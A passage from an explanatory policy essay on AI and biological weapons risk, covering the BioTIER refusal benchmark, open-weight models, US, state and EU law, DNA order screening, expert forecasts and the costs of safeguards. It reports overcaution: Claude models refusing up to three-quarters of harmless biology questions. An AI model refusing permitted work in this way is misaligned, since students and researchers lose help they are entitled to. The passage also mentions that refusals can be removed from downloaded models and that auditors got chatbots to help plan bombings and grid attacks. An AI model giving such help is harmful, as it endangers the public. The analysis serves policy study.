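- *Related Biology* (144 prompts) covers harmless questions that a model should always answer.

The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Three other AI models checked whether each answer contained what the user had asked for, but not whether it was correct or would work. A model that gives useless instructions therefore gets the same score as one that gives good ones.

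Models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the questions in the first two tiers combined. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98 per cent of them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) later included an even stricter model.

| Model | Risky requests refused | Harmless questions answered |
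|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May 2026 | 45.5% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | 73.5% | Within about two points of May |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | About 99% | 56.7% |

The strict models would refuse most users, including ordinary biology students, less often than the last column suggests. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to dangerous ones, and Claude's mistakes were concentrated in those ten.

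Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far more risky requests in July than in May and answered almost as many harmless ones as before. Opus 5.5 improved in the other direction, refusing fewer harmless requests within a week. Both companies had apparently changed only their filters, so better filters can reduce one kind of mistake without adding many of the other. Filters can also weaken. SecureBio found that one competitor's refusal rate fell from 88.5 to about 80 per cent in a month. Because filters can change this quickly, the report a company publishes when it releases a model may be out of date within weeks.

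### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures run on the developer's servers, so they do not work for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The download includes only the refusals trained into the model, and users can remove those. Even with the refusals intact, the strictest open-weight model in the BioTIER study refused only 47.1 per cent of risky requests.

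If open-weight models are still less than a year behind the leading closed ones, the best of them are now roughly as capable as the models for which companies adopted safeguards in 2025. They may be weaker in biology than in general, but finding out would require testing them.

Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that stays in place when someone downloads the model. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that they should exclude all microbiology of infectious diseases. He accepts that this would make the models less useful for some research. Marshall and colleagues would remove only the narrow material in their top tier, which would hinder research much less but depends on developers finding all of it.

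### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An AI model must be involved in one of a few ways, such as giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The casualty threshold is far below the millions Amodei fears. The Tokyo subway attack would have exceeded it, since by Transformer's count the attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50.

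SB 53 requires large developers to publish plans for assessing and reducing such risks, follow those plans, and report serious incidents to the state. The law lets companies choose their own safeguards and change their plans if they publish their reasons.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's. Anthropic supported both laws. Amodei prefers to start with transparency rules and add stricter ones as evidence of danger accumulates, though he wrote in January 2026 that it might soon be time for a law aimed specifically at biological weapons.

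In the European Union, legal duties for developers of general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must always assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. This includes the risk that their models make such attacks easier or more harmful, whether by helping beginners or experts. But signatories decide what level of risk is acceptable, much as they do under their own policies.

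The US Congress has many proposals to consider. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, August 2026) has a 15-page appendix of legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

### Checking DNA orders

However good an AI model's advice is, an attacker still needs physical material. Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it, which can screen the orders. Screening software compares each order with a list of sequences from dangerous germs and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, then fill the order, ask for more information or refuse. This works whichever chatbot the customer used, including an open-weight one with its refusals removed.

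For years such checks were voluntary. Amodei cites an MIT study in which they mostly failed, with 36 of 38 providers filling a test order that should have raised alarm. Making anything dangerous from the order would still have taken a great deal of skill, and the study doesn't show that an ordinary buyer could have done it.

The US government has been slow to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. In October 2023, President Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. The rule was due to take effect in April 2025. President Trump replaced it with an order that was meant to cover privately funded buyers as well, but the government missed the deadline for writing the new rules.

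The White House issued a DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has tested. New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that the software has not approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

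Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. But he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that screening is one measure among many. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

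The policy has a larger gap for the attackers who worry Amodei, because disturbed loners and apocalyptic sects usually don't have federal research grants. It affects them only if suppliers decide to screen all customers because they already have to screen grant holders. Some suppliers probably will, but one with only private customers has no obligation to screen and saves money by not doing so.

In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill, S. 3741, that would legally require screening. It and a House bill, H.R. 10197, were still pending on 12 November. If they do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge the bills into a law that covers every supplier, and hopes it will be enacted early in the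 next Congress. Major American DNA companies support a law for the whole market, partly because it would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

American rules could also affect suppliers elsewhere. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies might adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That might take less time than negotiating a treaty, but it would not reach companies that have no American customers.

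*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Because some suppliers would still not screen, it also wants enough secrecy that an attacker could not easily identify them.

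### If this, then that

Besides chatbots, the AI systems that matter in biology include specialised tools that predict the structure of proteins or design new ones. Most of these tools are open source. According to Transformer, researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no link between how open a tool was and how badly someone could misuse it, so developers were apparently not restricting access to the riskier ones.

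The RAND report *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, December 2026) proposes an "if-then" scheme for such tools. Governments and companies would agree in advance which capabilities are hazardous, what level of each should trigger action, and what the action should be. Lee argues that no mechanism currently ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools. Participants in workshops that RAND ran earlier and described in *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported the approach and preferred measurable signs of danger to broad hypothetical scenarios.

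The scheme is attractive because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is today can still agree on what to do if it becomes more dangerous. Sceptics give up little by accepting a restriction that would apply only after a result they do not expect. It is harder to agree on when a threshold has been crossed. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026) quotes a researcher who led another RAND report as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", although Anthropic had by then treated several of its models as having passed CB-1. Both can be right if they are using different thresholds.

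Open-source tools also pose a timing problem, because nobody can recall them after release. If testers discover a hazardous ability after thousands of people have downloaded a tool, restricting access to it will achieve little. An if-then rule for these tools therefore has to take effect before release, or even earlier. For example, if someone assembles a dataset that could give a tool a hazardous skill, developers would have to test for that skill before publishing any tool trained on that dataset.

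## How far should policy be built around this threat?

Published forecasts put the chance of a major human-caused epidemic at a fraction of one per cent a year, rising to a little over one per cent if AI proves good at guiding people through laboratory work. Such an epidemic could kill millions, so even these odds justify cheap precautions, but expensive or intrusive ones are harder to justify because the forecasts are mostly informed opinion.

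### What forecasters expect

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The forecasters gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

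The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if nobody could download the leading models, companies protected those models against jailbreaks, and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. No country has adopted all these safeguards. Anyone can download capable open-weight models, and the new American screening policy doesn't cover private buyers.

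These are the opinions of a small and unusual group. The organisers invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and 46 finished. The forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues that, with such a low response rate, the survey is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. People willing to spend that long on a survey about epidemics probably worry about them more than most, though they may also think harder about their answers. Parry and colleagues, who later asked a nearly identical question for the same institute, counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, so the figure for attacks alone would be lower.

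AI has since improved faster than the experts expected, at least on tests. Most thought models would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the yearly risk should then have been about 1.5 per cent. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts several months later, the median estimate was still 0.3 per cent. The second panel had a different mix of people, but the mismatch suggests that people overstate how much a future test result would change their minds. The second panel's estimates also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

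The median estimate of the risk then fell to 0.2 per cent after the Active Site trial, in which AI gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They said the risk would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Experts had underestimated how soon models would have the relevant knowledge, but they had also expected novices to be able to use it sooner than they could, so it is hard to guess whether their next forecasts will be too high or too low.

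### Would more wars raise the risk?

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, asked whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a great-power war would make catastrophic terrorism worse as AI improves. They treated expected harm as the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the damage per success. The table gives their judgements for a future with more advanced AI, using British intelligence analysts' terms, in which "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent and a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50 per cent.

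| What might change | More attempts? | More success? | More damage per attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills home from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps people plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps groups work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

They conclude that more of these wars would probably increase the expected harm. Their best evidence concerns drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly them. But the rise came before those reports, and human skill with fairly small weapons is all that has spread so far.

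Kempkey and colleagues warn that their ratings measure confidence in the direction of a change, not its size, so a "highly likely" increase could be tiny. They also assume in every rating that armed groups will get hold of sufficiently capable AI. Officials could use the assessment to help decide which groups to watch, but not how much to spend. It also has little bearing on lone offenders, most of whom have never been near a war zone.

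### Acting before there is proof

The case for precaution is that a company can later unblock harmless biology questions, but if it waits for proof of danger, that proof may be an epidemic that kills millions. Laboratory trials take so long that the models they test are out of date by the time the results appear. Amodei holds roughly this view, and Anthropic acted on it in 2025 when it added safeguards to a model it had not shown to be dangerous.

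One reply is that delay also kills people. If blocking a model delays a vaccine by a year, people die whom the vaccine would have saved, but nobody can identify them or hold anyone responsible. Precaution also has no obvious limit. The argument for blocking virology questions in a chatbot would also support closing virology departments, whose graduates are more capable than a novice with a chatbot. Supporters of precaution can answer that they would impose only restrictions with small drawbacks, but then they are weighing drawbacks against benefits, as their critics do.

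### Defences that work whoever attacks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most of the effort into defending against attacks rather than stopping dangerous abilities from spreading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that trying to stop the spread is brittle, because one leak or one careless developer can defeat it. They have also pointed out that a model often lacks the information to determine what an answer is for. A phishing email can look just like ordinary business correspondence, so an email filter is better placed to stop it than the model that wrote it. In biology, the equivalent defenses would include DNA screening, early detection of new diseases and fast vaccine production.

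David Manheim told Transformer that the vast majority of useful measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis said that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would bring the most benefit for the money. Such measures would help even if no terrorist ever made a virus. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* describes a 2026 survey in which 13 biosecurity specialists were slightly more worried about natural pathogens than about engineered ones.

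But a contagious disease can spread widely before doctors notice it, so good defences would reduce deaths without preventing them all. These defences also need funding when there is no outbreak. Transformer reports that in 2025 the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the US health department's staff and greatly weakened the agencies that trace diseases and fund medical research. Besides building resilience, Manheim would keep the microbiology of infectious diseases out of AI training data.

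### Is this another inflated alarm?

The political scientist John Mueller has argued for two decades that governments exaggerate terrorism and waste money fighting it. In 2011 he and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated that the increase in American domestic security spending after September 11 would be worth the cost only if it stopped more than four attacks a day on the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010.

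Forecasts about unconventional weapons have a poor record. Righetti notes that in a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 per cent. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in several bombings in 2007, so the forecast may have been technically right, but the explosions caused most of the deaths.

Righetti also mentions two analyses of nuclear terrorism that reached very different conclusions. Matthew Bunn's, from 2006, gave an illustrative 29 per cent chance of an attack over ten years. Mueller's, from 2009, listed 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome. With an even chance at each, a group would succeed about once in a million attempts (1 in 2^20). With a one-in-three chance at each, it would succeed about once in 3.5 billion. This method can make almost any plan look impossible if an analyst divides it into enough steps.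 It also treats the obstacles as independent, but a group that has overcome the first ten is probably unusually capable and has a better chance at the rest.

Sceptics make similar complaints about warnings that terrorists will use AI. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the feared uses are speculative worst cases. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Worst cases can justify almost any policy, particularly when they involve people who want to kill everyone. Thorstad thinks there are very few such people.

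False alarms can also do great harm. The anthrax letters strongly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, and in 2003 the administration invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had. But before September 11, senior officials had been so preoccupied with states like Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda. The episode is therefore an argument against being too confident that a threat is real or that it can be dismissed.

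Repeated false alarms are a good reason to distrust the people who raised them. They are weaker evidence that warnings about AI are wrong, because the earlier alarms often assumed that terrorists would acquire the necessary skill. People who worry about AI can name the tool that might supply that skill, and researchers can test it.

### Keeping models open

Restrictions on AI also determine who gets to use it. If only a few companies and the scientists they approve can use the best models for biology, those companies gain power over science, and laboratories they turn away fall behind. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) credits open-weight models with enabling breakthrough research and widening access to powerful tools.

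Restrictions on closed models may not work for long either. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones. He expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually but would rather wait for that to become clear than spend political effort on a ban now. He is writing about AI systems that escape human control, but the same gap would give governments about six months' warning before novices could download a dangerous model. That is little time for governments to act, given that the White House issued its DNA screening policy 15 months late.

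Özcan and colleagues reject a simple choice between open and closed models. An open-weight model can't be recalled once it is released, so releasing one calls for more care than releasing a closed model. People who dislike regulation also have a reason to support some precautions. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that a major attack involving AI could lead to heavy-handed rules, such as compulsory surveillance and limits on distributing models.

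### Governments can cause catastrophes too

The economist Robin Hanson raised a broader objection in a 2018 blog post named after Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had suggested that civilisation might need far more effective policing and global governance, and had said almost nothing about the downsides because he thought them well known. Hanson replied that anyone who looks for unfamiliar disasters that stronger government could prevent should also look for unfamiliar ones it could cause. For example, a world government that could stop any attacker could probably also stop anyone who tried to remove it.

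Both kinds of disaster are extreme and unlikely, and Hanson thinks it may be very hard to weigh one against the other. He cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", and worries that governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly. He would first make governments more competent, so the world could get the benefits of stronger governance with fewer of its dangers.

Hanson also doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous, because nobody had shown him data with such a trend. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a trend and found nothing strong. He also quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a lone person can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. Kelly's claim is doubtful. Andreas Lubitz killed 149 people by himself by crashing an airliner, although an arsonist in a crowded wooden city might have killed as many. In any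 case, nobody could predict what a contagious weapon would do from a trend in past attacks.

The objection is strong against worldwide surveillance. It is much weaker against DNA screening, which gives governments hardly any new power.

### When should a small chance of a huge loss decide?

Righetti estimates that if AI became good at coaching would-be attackers and nobody added safeguards, it would cause an extra 12,000 deaths a year on average. Most years would have no such deaths, so the average comes from very rare years in which millions would die. He values the average loss at about $100 billion a year, or a little over $8 million per death.

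Multiplying a probability by a loss is sound when the probability comes from long experience. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down, but it knows roughly how many. The method can also work for rarer events if the decision is the same at every plausible probability. One way to check is to calculate how likely a disaster must be for a measure to be worth its cost:

*Break-even probability = yearly cost of the measure ÷ (loss from one disaster × fraction of disasters prevented)*

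Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic of this kind would kill 2.5 million people, a loss of about $20 trillion at $8 million a death. A measure that cost $1 billion a year and prevented a third of such epidemics would be worth having if the yearly chance of one were above 0.015 per cent. Even without AI help, the bottom of his range is 0.02 per cent. A measure that cost $500 billion a year and prevented half of them would be worth having only if the yearly chance were above 5 per cent. That is five times his best estimate with AI help, but well below the top of that range, 13 per cent. The calculation therefore supports the cheap measure fairly clearly but doesn't settle whether the expensive one is worth having.

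Carpenter and colleagues argue that better calculations won't settle such cases because, with advanced AI, people can't even list everything that might happen. This goes beyond the uncertainty described by the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. They propose that underwriters assess hypothetical disasters, as in American terrorism insurance, where federal law makes insurers estimate their losses from detailed scenarios such as a radioactive bomb in a city. These assessments help more with estimating the size of a loss than its probability.

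The argument also becomes unreliable when the possible loss has no limit. A commenter on *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argued that preventing pandemics is worthwhile whether the chance of one is 0.1 or 10 per cent, because the future could be so enormous. By that reasoning, even a one-in-a-trillion chance might justify prevention. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet. However unlikely the mugger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward can make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

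The post's writer replied that nobody knows enough about the distant future to include it in the calculation, and put the chance that a biological disaster would end humanity at about one in ten million. The possible deaths of people alive now are enough to justify most policies against epidemics, even without considering the distant future.

### Novices, experts and ordinary attacks

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than novices. A disgruntled virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same AI. Righetti's central estimate is that biologists with doctorates would make about two-thirds of lone attempts to release a virus today, but less than a quarter if AI became a good coach. Most of the rest would then come from science graduates. Focusing on people without specialist training therefore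 makes sense if AI coaching works, but the largest trial so far found little sign that it did. Righetti's model leaves out states, which he says need a separate analysis.

AI companies have a practical reason to concentrate on novices, because a filter can delay someone who depends on a chatbot but does little against a virologist who doesn't. This focus makes sense only if someone else is dealing with the virologist, for example by checking who works in high-risk laboratories. A government that took its priorities from AI companies' safety policies could easily neglect that work.

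Conventional attacks are also easy to neglect. Breaking Defense recommends that AI companies give them about the same priority as CBRN attacks and hire specialists in terrorism. The recorded cases support this, since attackers who used AI have relied on familiar weapons. Juelich reports that investigators from the American audit office got chatbots to help plan bombings and attacks on the electricity grid. In a typical decade, better safeguards against bomb plots might save more lives than a virology filter, because the filter is meant to prevent an attack that may never happen. Companies can do both, but each additional subject they block will make their chatbots refuse more harmless questions.

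### Predicting the first major attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues make predictions that events could prove wrong. They want to help prevent such an attack or, failing that, to make the debate after it better informed. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the interview, Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, he named two things that he thinks people can predict:

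- The attack will probably be biological, chemical or digital, the kinds that AI companies and government institutes mainly worry about.
- The attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

The first follows partly from the paper's scope, which is limited to those kinds of attack. A truck bombing planned with a chatbot could easily kill or injure more than 50 people, and on present evidence it seems more likely to happen first. The second would be wrong only if the attacker used a closed model with good safeguards, but after a massacre most people would say the safeguards had been poor. A fair test would use ratings published before the attack, such as BioTIER scores.

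If Casper is right about the model, adding safeguards to the best-protected chatbots would do little to prevent the first major attack. Open-weight releases, physical materials and companies with weak safeguards would deserve more of policymakers' attention.

### What each measure would cost

| Measure | If the threat proves small | If the threat proves large |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, disease monitoring and hospital preparedness | Expensive, but useful in natural epidemics | Fewer deaths, whoever caused the outbreak |
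| DNA screening for every buyer | Small costs and delays for laboratories | Stops some attackers, including those with open-weight models |
| Biology filters on closed models | Patients and scientists get needless refusals | Delays novices until open-weight models catch up |
| Background checks in high-risk laboratories | Paperwork, and some people unfairly lose work | Might stop an insider, whom filters would miss |
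| A ban on releasing the most capable open-weight models | Slower research and more power for a few companies | Large benefit if every major developer complies, much less if one does not |
| Worldwide surveillance | Lost privacy, and a ready tool for tyrants | Could stop nearly every attack |

Universal DNA screening looks worthwhile under almost any published estimate, because it costs little and works whichever AI model an attacker used. Preparedness costs far more, but natural epidemics would justify much of the spending even if no attack ever came. AI filters hinder scientists, though companies can adjust them quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3 per cent of BioTIER's harmless questions to 56.7 per cent within a week, while still refusing nearly all the risky ones.

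A ban on open-weight releases is harder to judge. Although a government can lift a ban, it can't recall models released before the ban began, so waiting has risks too. Testing each leading model for dangerous biological abilities before release would be much less burdensome than a general ban, and would show which models, if any, developers should hold back.

One danger of a surveillance system is that a government that has built it may never agree to dismantle it. Bostrom's argument for surveillance depends on a weapon of mass destruction that is easy to make, and nobody has yet shown that such a weapon is possible.
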